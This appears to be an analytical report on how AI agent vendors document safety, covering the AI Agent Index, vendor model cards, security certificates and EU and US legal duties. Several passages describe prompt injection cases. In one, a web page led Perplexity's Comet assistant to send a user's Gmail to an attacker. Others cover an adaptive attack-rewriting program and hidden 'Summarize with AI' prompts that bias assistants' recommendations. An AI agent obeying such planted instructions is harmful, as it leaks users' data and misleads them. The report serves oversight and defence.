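To qualify for the Index, an agent had to be a general-purpose product that anyone could obtain and use without programming skills. It had to work with little supervision, choose its own tools and change things outside the chat window. It also had to be widely searched for or come from a prominent company, such as one worth at least $1 billion. The Index therefore covers well-known products such as ChatGPT Agent and Microsoft Copilot Studio, but not a specialised tool for handling insurance claims.

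| Type of agent | Products | Safety entries | Entries with no information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enterprise agents, which automate business processes | 13 | 104 | 69 (66%) |
| Browser agents, which operate websites or devices | 5 | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Chat agents, which are assistants with access to tools | 12 | 96 | 42 (44%) |

The eight safety fields cover guardrails, isolation from other systems, the risks tested, internal test results, outside testing, capability benchmarks, rewards for reporting flaws, and known incidents. The counts for individual fields are more informative than the total because a buyer needs a safety test more than a capability benchmark. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about outside testing for 23.

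Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that trained the underlying model. Almost all the other agents also relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, but the researchers recorded only information about the agent itself and gave vendors no credit for the model developer's tests. The Index is therefore a good measure of what product deployers add to the documents they get from developers, and most added little.

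Model developers have some advantages in documenting risk. OpenAI, for example, controls both the model and the software around it in ChatGPT Agent, and already employs people to write system cards. But ordinary API access is enough for most tests of a finished product, so limited access can't explain why so many vendors published no results.

Vendors were also more willing to publish capability results than safety results. Nine of the 30 agents had scores on capability benchmarks, often without safety results. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* adds that 13 of the agents had "frontier levels" of autonomy, and that vendors disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of these. Staufer describes the imbalance as a weaker form of "safety washing", in which companies publish reassuring principles and little evidence.

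Several vendors left safeguards to their customers. Seven of the 13 enterprise agents let customers set up guardrails but had no documented isolation from other systems. For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no evidence that the product tells people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Enterprise vendors generally expect the business customer to make this disclosure. An insurer that puts such an agent on its website would have to notify policyholders itself.

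### What "none found" means

Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence with the companies, and did not test the agents' behaviour. They wrote "none found" when they found no information and "none" when they had confirmed that something did not exist. A company that ran thorough tests but kept the results private would get the same entry as one that ran no tests.

The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entries. About a quarter replied, and only four sent substantive comments, so some mistakes may remain. However, a second researcher reviewed each entry, and the team had to resolve disagreements over only 37 of 1,350. The team read documents in English and Mandarin, so it may have missed any published only in other languages.

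The total number of gaps is slightly uncertain. Staufer and colleagues report 227 entries without information across all 45 fields, while the University of Cambridge gives 198. The gaps in safety information are so large that this difference doesn't affect the main finding.

The Index is therefore strong evidence of what a careful buyer could have found at the end of 2025, but weaker evidence of what the companies had done, as one of its examples shows.

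### Perplexity's Comet

Comet is a web browser with a built-in AI assistant. Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, released it in July 2025. The assistant can read, click and type on web pages, including those the user has signed in to. A user might ask it to sort an inbox or order groceries. Staufer and colleagues placed Comet at the top of their autonomy scale because it worked through tasks without asking for approval, though the user could stop it.

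The AI Agent Index's entry for Perplexity's Comet lists the underlying model as "unsure". The researchers found that Perplexity had defences against prompt injection and had published research on the subject, but they found no safety results or outside testing for Comet.

In August 2025, Brave, which makes a competing browser, disclosed that Perplexity's Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection. Instructions hidden in a web page could redirect its assistant. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* reports that Perplexity worked with Brave to fix the flaw, but that Brave found another way to inject instructions, through screenshots, two months later. According to PPC Land, Perplexity did not publish an account of which weaknesses it had fixed and which remained.

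Perplexity commissioned an outside test before it launched Comet. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes the April 2025 audit, in which the security firm showed that a malicious web page could make the assistant send a user's Gmail messages to an attacker. Perplexity's security lead said the work helped the company find and fix these weaknesses before launch.

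Trail of Bits published its account of the Comet audit in February 2026, after the Index's cut-off date. The researchers were right that they could find no public record of outside testing, although testing had taken place. Early users of Comet could not have known about the audit either. The account is useful because it describes attacks that worked, but it covers a pre-launch version of Comet and doesn't include results from a later retest.

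Perplexity has also published research on detecting such attacks. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project by Perplexity and two American universities, started with almost 1.1 million web pages that a browser agent had read in real use and that automatic checks had flagged as suspicious. Three AI models classified 58,036 of them as containing a genuine attempt to redirect the agent. After replacing private details and discarding poor examples, the researchers kept 32,187 of these attacks and added 6,488 from an earlier collection.

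They paired each attacked page with a copy that was identical except for the attack, so that a detector couldn't score well just by learning which topics or layouts attackers prefer. They then asked 16 models to identify the attacked pages. GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate of the general-purpose models on the pages' HTML code, but it wrongly flagged about 14% of the harmless pages, and a browser that relied on it would interrupt its user each time.

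The researchers also trained a much smaller detector, which wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless pages in HTML and up to 7.4% in other text formats. The comparison favours their detector, because they trained it on other pages from the same collection. They built it by fine-tuning an openly available model from Alibaba's Qwen family and name the exact version, so Perplexity can evidently document a model's origin.

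Other results from the project are less reassuring. Some models recognised an attack when asked to look for one, but obeyed the same attack while carrying out a task. The researchers also built a program that rewrites failed attacks based on the agent's responses. The rewritten attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average, and some that had originally worked on only a few percent of tasks reached 95%. A vendor that tests its agent against a fixed list of attacks may therefore greatly overestimate how well the agent would resist someone who keeps trying.

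Chen and colleagues ran these attacks on agents in a simulated environment with invented personal data. A company deciding whether to let its staff use Comet can learn a lot about the danger from this research, but it would need separate tests of Comet, which has its own defences, to estimate how often attacks succeed.

### HubSpot's agents

HubSpot sells software that companies use to manage sales, marketing and customer service. Its Breeze agents use the records in that software for tasks such as answering support questions or researching possible customers. Businesses can also build their own agents. An insurer might build one that reads policyholders' messages and prepares notes for its staff.

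When Staufer and colleagues studied Breeze in 2025, it supported only OpenAI's models and selected one automatically. HubSpot required approval for an agent's actions by default, but agents triggered automatically, such as by a change to a record, could act without it. HubSpot used PurpleLlama, a set of safety tools from Meta, and had the security firm PacketLabs do a penetration test, in which testers try to break into a system. The researchers found no published methods or results for the test.

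They describe the finished agent as a joint product of HubSpot and its customer, each of which needs information from the other. HubSpot's later documents show how much of that information customers get.

HubSpot's *Developer updates for January 2026* (2026) announced that many agents would now use GPT-5 by default instead of GPT-4.1. On 12 January, HubSpot automatically switched agents created before 1 December. The change did not affect its Customer, Prospecting and Data agents. HubSpot helpfully named both models and gave the date, so a customer could find OpenAI's documentation. But it promised only better reasoning and performance, and didn't advise customers to repeat their tests. An insurer that had checked its agent in November could have been running a different model in January.

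HubSpot also publishes what it calls model cards, which cover its own models and those of outside companies. In April 2026, its *Breeze Agents* covered 14 agents. Each entry briefly describes the agent's job, shows in a diagram how data moves through the models, and lists security controls. The written entries contain no test results.

HubSpot's cards list the same controls for all 14 agents. The controls are NIST's risk management framework and two documents from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. One is a checklist for AI projects, and the other lists the ten main risks in applications that use language models, including prompt injection. These are sensible references, but an agent that answers customers' questions can cause different harm from one that drafts social media posts, and the shared list of controls doesn't reflect this. HubSpot says the cards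 let a customer's security team "review and verify" its safeguards. The list shows which guidance HubSpot used, but the team would need test results to verify that the safeguards work.

HubSpot gives customers considerable responsibility for their agents. Its *Agent Builder* page promises, "You set the guardrails; your agents work inside them." According to *Create and customize agents in the agent builder* (July 2026), the customer writes the agent's instructions, chooses its actions and data, and decides who may use it. HubSpot then recommends running the agent on sample inputs, checking that it uses the right data, follows the expected format and makes no mistakes, and repeating this until the results are consistent.

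These steps should catch many ordinary errors, but they don't include testing the agent with a hostile message. That omission matters more now than it would have in 2025. Staufer and colleagues thought then that Breeze's focus on a company's internal data limited the harm it could do outside the company. By July 2026, customers could let their agents browse the web, change customer records and connect to outside systems. If the insurer turned on all three, its agent could read an attacker's instructions on a web page and act on them in policyholders' files.

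HubSpot's documentation is stronger on data protection. In January 2026, HubSpot told customers where to find a list of the AI companies that process their data and the processing locations. Its contracts prohibit these companies from training models on customers' data, and it requires them to delete the data immediately "where possible". HubSpot also reviews each company's security and privacy practices. The insurer could use much of this in its data protection impact assessment.

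### Vendors that list their models

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run IT support and other internal services. It is more open than many vendors about whose models it uses. In a card from March 2026, it names 11 outside models: four from OpenAI, three from Google and four from Anthropic. It also lists the platform that supplies each model, such as Microsoft Azure for the OpenAI models and Amazon's cloud for the Anthropic models.

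ServiceNow states that it has not trained, fine-tuned or otherwise modified the other developers' models it uses. The developers' system cards therefore describe the same models that ServiceNow's customers use, but not the instructions and tools used with them. Apple's customers have no comparable statement about Gemini.

The card is less clear about where ServiceNow uses each model. It links Claude Opus 4.6 to Build Agent, a tool that writes code, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to a set of prediction features. It gives the other nine models almost identical descriptions, which include summarising text, holding conversations and "autonomous decision-making". A customer whose agent wrongly closes a support request could not tell from the card which of the nine caused the error.

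ServiceNow's card has no test results or list of limitations. The company offers the models "as-is" and refers customers to documents from the companies that trained them. But the links labelled as system cards for GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini lead to OpenAI's launch announcements. ServiceNow could not have linked to a system card for GPT-4.1, because OpenAI released that model in April 2025 without one, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

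Any product document that relies on the model's developer to describe the model's risks has this weakness. Customers get useful information only if the developer has documented those risks and the vendor links to the right document. ServiceNow could have checked both when it wrote the card.

Salesforce, which competes with HubSpot, separates its own models from other companies' models. *How we build trusted AI* describes its model cards as public summaries for "Salesforce-owned models", covering each model's purpose, limits, risks and some evaluation results. Microsoft does something similar for its MAI models. It makes sense for a model's owner to document its training, but customers also need evidence about products that use an outside model. Staufer and colleagues examined tools for building agents, including Salesforce's Agentforce, and found optional guardrails and little information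 about built-in protections.

Salesforce publishes a detailed list of outside models for one of its products, MuleSoft, which connects business systems. The list covers the models behind each AI feature and the data the feature uses. For example, a feature that extracts information from documents can use any of seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Microsoft doesn't publish such a list for each Copilot feature, though MuleSoft's example suggests that it could. The MuleSoft list doesn't show which of the seven models read a particular invoice, so a customer investigating a mistake also needs a record of the model used for that request.

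Other vendors use formats that are easier to read or more complete. Twilio, which sells communications software, has an "AI Nutrition Facts" label, modelled on food labels. On the label for its Agent Copilot, which helps call-centre staff, Twilio states whether the feature is optional and whether customers' data trains the base model. Twilio also lists the base models, but one entry, "Google Vertex", is a platform that offers many models, and another, GPT-3.5, is now very old. A short label is helpful only if the vendor fills it in precisely and keeps it up to date.

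DataRobot, which sells a platform for building AI applications, instead collects links to the model developers' own documents in its *AI Policy*. For Amazon's Nova Premier model, the policy links to the terms of service, acceptable use rules, technical documentation, copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Customers can find these documents without having to work out which ones exist.

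### What security certificates cover

Vendors are much more likely to publish a security certificate than a safety result. Staufer and colleagues found documented compliance standards for all but five of the 30 agents. Business buyers have asked software companies for these certificates for years, so many vendors already had them before they added AI. The researchers conclude that enterprise vendors treat safety mainly as a matter of compliance and data security.

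SOC 2 is the certificate that appears most often in these vendors' documents. An independent accounting firm examines how a company protects its systems and data, using criteria from the American professional body for accountants. Every SOC 2 audit covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy, and whether its systems process data completely and accurately. In a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses the design of the company's controls on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, which HubSpot has, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months.

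A Type 2 report is valuable to the insurer, which doesn't want HubSpot's employees reading policyholders' files, because it can show that an outsider checked who had access. But it doesn't show whether an agent invents policy terms, and a prompt injection attack doesn't require anyone to break into the vendor's systems. In the attack on Comet, the assistant used access that its user already had. Perplexity's compliance list included SOC 2, which is consistent with Comet having this flaw.

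Unlike a badge on a website, the full SOC 2 report lists the controls that customers must operate themselves for the system to be secure. It also identifies important suppliers, whose own controls the auditor may leave out of the examination. If a vendor's report excludes OpenAI's controls, the insurer would need separate evidence about OpenAI. Companies usually share the full report only under a confidentiality agreement, so buyers should ask for it and check whether it covers the AI product.

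ISO 42001 is more relevant to AI, but it applies to how an organisation manages its AI work. To get the certificate, a company has to set policies for that work, assess the risks and effects of its systems, assign responsibilities and keep improving its procedures. Auditors check that it does these things. They do not certify that a particular model is accurate or that an agent resists attacks. A company with the certificate has probably thought about these risks more systematically than a company without one, but the insurer can't learn from the certificate what the company found.

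Some items on vendors' compliance pages are not certificates. The Index lists GDPR and HIPAA among HubSpot's compliance credentials, but GDPR is the EU's data protection regulation and HIPAA is an American law on health information. A vendor that lists them usually means that it complies or can help its customers comply. NIST's risk management framework is voluntary guidance, and NIST does not certify companies that follow it. A buyer who sees all of these displayed as similar badges could easily overestimate how much an outsider has checked.

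### Reports under the Hiroshima framework

Some companies also answer a common set of questions from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, about how they manage AI risks. The OECD publishes their answers. Its reporting framework grew out of a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI, which the G7 countries agreed in 2023 through the Hiroshima process. Both model developers and companies that deploy AI products can take part.

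Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company-wide processes for classifying risks, testing systems and responding to incidents. It distinguishes between "restricted" uses, which have specific limits, "sensitive" uses, which need extra review, and "unsupported" uses, for which Microsoft did not design or evaluate the system. These categories help explain the warnings in Microsoft's product cards, but they don't show how any one product performed.

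The report is more detailed than the Copilot cards on how Microsoft runs its automated tests. One AI model plays a hostile user and talks to the system under test, and another rates the conversations, following instructions from human experts. Microsoft compares the model's ratings with people's ratings and adjusts the instructions when the two differ. As in its newer cards, Microsoft doesn't report how often the model's ratings and people's ratings agreed.

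Microsoft wrote in the same report that it planned to improve its measurements and "provide transparency through safety scorecards". It didn't specify who would see the scorecards, and the Copilot card it published ten months later contained no scores. Parts of the report are also out of date. Microsoft tracked three severe dangers under its framework for frontier models in April 2025 and now tracks five.

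A shared questionnaire makes companies easier to compare because each has to address the same subjects. But the companies write their own answers, and some questions allow very short ones. Microsoft's complete answer to the framework's question about whether it used incident reports to help identify risks was "yes". A deployer could answer every question truthfully without mentioning whose model its main product uses.

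The reports can still be useful to companies further down the chain. One of DataRobot's links for Amazon's copyright policy leads to a report on the OECD's site. A company may well have a single copyright policy for all its models, so a company-wide report is a sensible place to explain it.

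## What the law requires each company to write and pass on

Companies mostly decide what goes into a product card, but the law requires them to pass some information to each other. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules, though they don't cover every step in the supply chain. OpenAI has to give Microsoft a file on each GPT model it supplies for Copilot in Europe, but the Act doesn't require Microsoft to give a similar file on Copilot to an insurer that uses it for ordinary office work.

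### The model developer's file

The Act sets separate duties for developers of "general-purpose AI models", a category that includes GPT, Claude and Gemini. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires these developers to write documentation for regulators and for companies that plan to build on their models. The documentation for regulators covers training, testing and evaluation results, and developers provide it on request. The documentation for companies must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act.

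The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the product deployers' file. The developer must describe the model's intended tasks, the kinds of product it can go into, and its usage policy, licence, architecture and number of parameters. The developer must also explain how to connect the model to other software, how much text the model can take in, what type of data went into training, where that data came from, and how the developer selected and cleaned it.

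The list doesn't include safety test results, so a developer could cover every item without disclosing how often its model produces made-up facts or how often jailbreaks succeed. It would be hard to argue that such a file gave a product deployer a good understanding of the model's limitations, so the general requirement probably goes beyond the list. The public system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic contain far more about safety than Annex XII requires, but the file may add facts that developers of closed models rarely publish, such as the number of parameters, though developers can protect their trade secrets. The file doesn't have to be public, so the insurer may never see it.

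Most large developers follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) commits them to keeping their documentation up to date and giving product deployers the relevant parts. They record everything in one template, the Model Documentation Form. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says the form marks each item for product deployers, national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising these models. A product deployer therefore receives an extract from the form.

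Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025. xAI, whose Grok model is available in Copilot Studio, signed only the safety chapter. It has the same legal duty to inform product deployers but must show its compliance in some other way.

A developer doesn't have to prepare either set of documentation if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, architecture and instructions for use. This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. Perplexity built its attack detector on an open model from Alibaba, so it may have had no right to documentation on that model.

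These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models on the Copilot Studio card, came out in May 2025, so Anthropic may not yet owe Microsoft a file on it.

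### When modifying a model brings new duties

A company that fine-tunes another company's model could become the provider of a new model and have to write its own documentation, but guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025 make this rare. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the company takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, it has to document only what it changed.

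Suppose a developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model with 100 billion parameters. The threshold is then 10²⁵ operations. An insurer fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read, which might be 75 million words of letters and contracts. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 10¹¹ parameters × 10⁸ tokens = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations

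The insurer has used about 1/170,000 of the threshold amount. To cross the threshold, it would need to train the model on roughly 17 trillion tokens, far more text than any insurer has.

The insurer may not know how much computing power the original training took, because Annex XII doesn't require the developer to disclose it. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company that can't estimate the figure uses a fallback threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. In the example, the fallback threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is stricter than the true threshold but still some 55,000 times what the insurer used. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework has the same one-third rule and the same fallback for systemic-risk models.

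Computing power is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. A company that weakened a model's refusals with a little fine-tuning would not have to write new documentation for the model.

The threshold may matter for Apple. If Apple trained its own general-purpose models and used Gemini's answers only to refine them, Apple is their provider and must inform app developers who build on them. If AFM 3 Cloud Pro began as a version of Gemini, Apple would become its provider only if its further training passed the one-third threshold. Otherwise, Google would keep the provider's duties for that model.

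A product deployer can also inherit these duties without changing the model. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the original developer remains responsible for the model unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market. If a company sells in the EU a product containing the model despite that exclusion, the Commission treats the company as the model's provider.

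### High-risk products

The Act requires much more documentation for "high-risk" AI systems. These include tools that rank job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance, but not tools that summarise supplier disputes.

The high-risk duties described here don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the change took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

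Products already on the market when the rules start to apply can generally stay there without meeting them, as long as their design does not change significantly. The Omnibus recitals do not settle whether replacing the underlying model is a significant change. If it is, vendors that switch models every few months could lose the exemption within weeks instead of keeping it for years.

Suppose the insurer buys an applicant-ranking tool that a software firm built on GPT. The firm is the provider of a high-risk system, and OpenAI supplies a component. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the two must agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help OpenAI will give the firm so that it can comply. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of things a supplier might provide, which makes clear that model developers are covered.

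The Act leaves the details to the companies. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) works through what a firm like this might need. To manage risks, it would want to know which risks OpenAI had identified, what OpenAI had tested and which safeguards it had added. The firm could test the accuracy of its finished product itself, but OpenAI's results would help it find the causes of errors. It would also need to be warned promptly about new weaknesses. The firm must keep the logs it controls, but a company that reaches a model through an API usually can't see the developer's logs.

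Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank. Apple and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the series, though CERRE states that they are not responsible for its contents.

The written agreement works less well when the chain is longer. If the firm builds its tool on Copilot, it has a contract with Microsoft and perhaps none with OpenAI. Schnurr points out that Article 25(4) mentions only agreements between the high-risk provider and its suppliers. Read literally, it would require OpenAI to share information with a firm it doesn't know, but not with Microsoft. Schnurr proposes that each company deal with its direct supplier, so that OpenAI's information reaches the firm through Microsoft. He acknowledges that the Act gives little detail on how OpenAI should pass information to Microsoft. Microsoft would at least receive OpenAI's Article 53 file.

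The supplier only has to share information necessary for a specific obligation under the Act, so OpenAI could refuse a vague request for everything it knows about GPT. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, which would help small firms that lack the bargaining power to write their own.

### When the customer becomes the provider

If the insurer's personnel department ranked applicants with Copilot instead of the specialised tool, the insurer would have changed the purpose of a general product to a high-risk one, and the Act would treat the insurer as the provider. The insurer would then have to write the technical documentation and carry out the assessments that a software firm would normally do.

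Microsoft would have to help. The Omnibus specified that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This is considerably more than Microsoft publishes in its Copilot cards.

But the original provider does not have this duty if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to become a high-risk one. The February card for Microsoft 365 Copilot gives conflicting advice on employment decisions, so it doesn't clearly rule them out. Unless Microsoft's contracts rule them out, an insurer could reasonably argue that Microsoft must cooperate.

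### Instructions and the customer's duties

A high-risk product must come with instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to state the product's intended purpose, the accuracy customers can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and the known circumstances that could lower it. They must also cover resistance to errors and attacks, foreseeable misuse, human oversight and, when appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. For example, the firm selling the recruitment tool might have to disclose that the tool ranks older applicants less accurately.

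Microsoft's Copilot cards would not meet this standard because they contain no accuracy figures. They don't have to, since Microsoft does not sell Copilot as a high-risk system. But Article 13 is evidence that lawmakers thought business customers could use test results and should have them.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the insurer to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, and make sure any data it controls is relevant and representative. The insurer must also tell its workers' representatives and affected staff before it uses the tool at work, inform the people whose applications it ranks, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it thinks the tool poses a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using it and inform the seller and the authorities.

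If data protection law requires the insurer to write a data protection impact assessment, Article 26 of the AI Act requires it to use the seller's instructions when writing it. An insurer that used a high-risk tool to price life or health policies would also have to assess the tool's effect on people's fundamental rights.

For products that aren't high-risk, the Act's main requirement is disclosure. These rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*. A company that makes a chatbot generally has to design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, but it doesn't have to tell them how often the chatbot is wrong. EU data protection law also requires a company that processes personal data for a customer, as Microsoft does with Copilot, to help that customer with its impact assessment. This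 help concerns the risks of processing personal data, so it would not usually include an error rate for contract summaries.

Who checks the paperwork also depends on who developed the model. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office alone generally supervises a product if its maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the model, though the European Parliament and Council kept exceptions for some sectors. ChatGPT would usually come under the AI Office. National authorities normally supervise products built only on another company's model. Copilot could be difficult to place because it uses both Microsoft's models and licensed ones.

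### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companies that train "frontier" models, meaning those that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. By the time it releases such a model, the developer must publish a report that states the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can include the report in a system card. Companies that deploy products built on the model can use the published report, but the law doesn't require developers to give them separate documentation.

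New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. New York requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

Neither law applies to a company that only builds on a licensed model. SB 53 doesn't require Microsoft to write a report for using Claude in Copilot, although it would require one for a frontier model that Microsoft trained itself. SB 53 counts the original training and later fine-tuning together, but it doesn't say plainly how it applies when different companies do each.

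Colorado regulates the use of AI in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, so its law can apply to product deployers no matter who trained the model. The state passed its first version in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. A company that supplies decision-making technology will have to tell its business customers about the technology's intended uses, known limitations and kinds of training data. Those customers will have to notify the people affected and explain unfavourable decisions. A firm that sells a recruitment tool built on GPT could therefore have to give its Colorado customers documentation that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't require it to give them.

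### Federal purchasing rules

The US government also obtains documentation as a customer. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memo known as M-26-04, instructs federal agencies that buy a large language model to request the usage policy; the model, system or data cards; guidance for users; and a way to report bad outputs. They must also ask how a model was developed and how it operates when it comes inside another product. National security systems are exempt.

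The memo carries out an executive order against ideological bias in AI, so it deals mainly with whether models are truthful and politically neutral. A system card will cover much more than that, but an agency that follows the memo might never ask about prompt injection.

Vought recognises in the memo that many agencies buy models through resellers or inside other companies' software, and that what these vendors can disclose depends on how willing the model's developer is to cooperate. An agency that wants more detail can ask a vendor that didn't develop the model what it has added, including standing instructions, filters and fine-tuning. A developer's system card can't contain this information, but the memo doesn't require agencies to ask for it. The memo will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

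The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for many agencies, has gone further. It issued contract language on AI ahead of formal rulemaking, the news site FedScoop reported on 1 October (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gives 19 October as the date the language took effect.

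According to PubKGroup, the June draft divided the supply chain into developers, system operators, system integrators and service providers, and required contractors to pass the relevant duties on to subcontractors in those roles. It also exempted commercial products with an embedded language model, which could leave out much ordinary office software. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported in August that Microsoft, Palantir and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the revised draft, and the GSA made some of the changes that industry groups had requested.

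Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported this month. The promise is part of a voluntary accord signed in September. Microsoft and Apple are not among the six. Copilot's two best-known outside suppliers will therefore have auditors under the accord, but Microsoft has made no such commitment for Copilot itself.

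### Snap's My AI

A British case shows what can happen when a regulator finds that a deployer's own assessment is not thorough enough. In February 2023 Snap added My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT technology, to its messaging app Snapchat for paying subscribers. That April, Snap opened it to all users, many of them teenagers.

Snap had written four versions of a data protection impact assessment for My AI, as UK law requires for high-risk processing. On 6 October 2023, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, issued a preliminary enforcement notice. It provisionally found that none of the four versions met the legal requirements, and it was particularly concerned about users aged 13 to 17. John Edwards, the head of the ICO, described a "worrying failure" by Snap to identify and assess the risks. A final notice could have forced Snap to withdraw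 My AI from the UK until it had done an adequate assessment.

Snap submitted a fifth version in November. It described the data processing in more detail, examined the risks to teenagers more closely and explained the safeguards. In May 2024 the ICO concluded that this version complied with the law and closed the case without a final notice or a fine. It told other companies to treat the investigation as a "warning shot".

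The ICO pursued Snap, although OpenAI had trained the model. Snap chose to put a chatbot among teenagers' conversations with their friends and decided what happened to the data. OpenAI could describe how GPT behaved, but it could not have assessed those choices in a system card. The outcome is weaker evidence about safety, because the ICO found that Snap had assessed the risks properly, not that My AI gave teenagers good answers.

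Snap had to write the assessment because it decided why and how to use its users' data. But when an insurer uses Copilot at work, the insurer usually makes that decision about its own data, so it has to write the assessment, with Microsoft's help. The insurer didn't build the product, and a third company may have trained the model.

### Duties by party

| Party | What it must write or pass on | For whom | When |
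| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | File on the model's capabilities, limitations and training data | Companies building on the model | EU: since August 2025; older models by August 2027 |
| Model developer | Training and testing documentation, with evaluation results | EU and national regulators, on request | EU: since August 2025; older models by August 2027 |
| Frontier model developer | Transparency report; large developers add risk assessments | The public | California: since January 2026; New York: similar duties from January 2027 |
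| Company that modifies a model with over a third of the original computing power | Model documentation for the changes | Regulators and companies building on the modified model | EU: since August 2025 |
| Product deployer, ordinary product | Notice that people are dealing with AI | End users | EU: since August 2026 |
| Product deployer, high-risk product | Written agreement with suppliers; instructions with accuracy figures | Suppliers; business customers | EU: December 2027 or August 2028 |
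| Supplier of technology for important decisions | Intended uses, limitations and kinds of training data | Business customers | Colorado: from January 2027 |
| Vendor selling a language model to a US federal agency | Usage policy, available cards, user guidance and a feedback channel, as the agency requests | The agency | Since December 2025 |
| Company that decides how to use personal data, such as Snap or the insurer | Data protection impact assessment, if the risk is high | Itself; the regulator can ask for it | EU and UK: already in force |
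| Business customer, high-risk product | Logs, incident reports and notices to people affected | Seller, authorities, staff and applicants | EU: December 2027 or August 2028 |

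## Risks that fall between the two sets of documents

A model developer can document how its model responds to hostile text, and a product deployer can document what its product is connected to, but some failures depend on both. For example, a model that obeys an instruction hidden in an email can leak private files only if somebody has given it access to them and a way to send them out. Even if both companies' documents are accurate, a customer may be unable to judge how likely such a leak is. Similar gaps occur when a safeguard exists only in the developer's own products, when the developer can't see how a customer uses its model, and when somebody adds tools, data or training after testing.

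### Prompt injection in two documents

Prompt injection is now used for marketing as well as theft. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies, in 14 industries, hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on the web. The prompts instruct an AI assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If an employee of the insurer clicked one of these buttons and later asked for a comparison of software suppliers, the answer might favour that company, and nothing in it would look harmful. Microsoft says it has added defences to Copilot against such prompts.

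A customer who wants to know how well those defences work would probably start with the February card for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft tested for "indirect jailbreak", its name for this type of attack, but published no result. The card lists Claude Opus 4.5 as one of Copilot's models, and Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) does include results. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, produced them by attacking several models while the models used tools to carry out simulated tasks.

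| | Microsoft 365 Copilot card | Claude Opus 4.5 system card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the company reports testing | Copilot's response to hostile text | The model's response to attacks during simulated tasks |
| Microsoft's safeguards | On | Absent |
| Result | Not published | Attacks succeeded about 5% of the time with one attempt, a third with ten, and over 60% with 100 |
| What it leaves to the other company | Known limitations of the model's output | The data, permissions and filters that the product adds |

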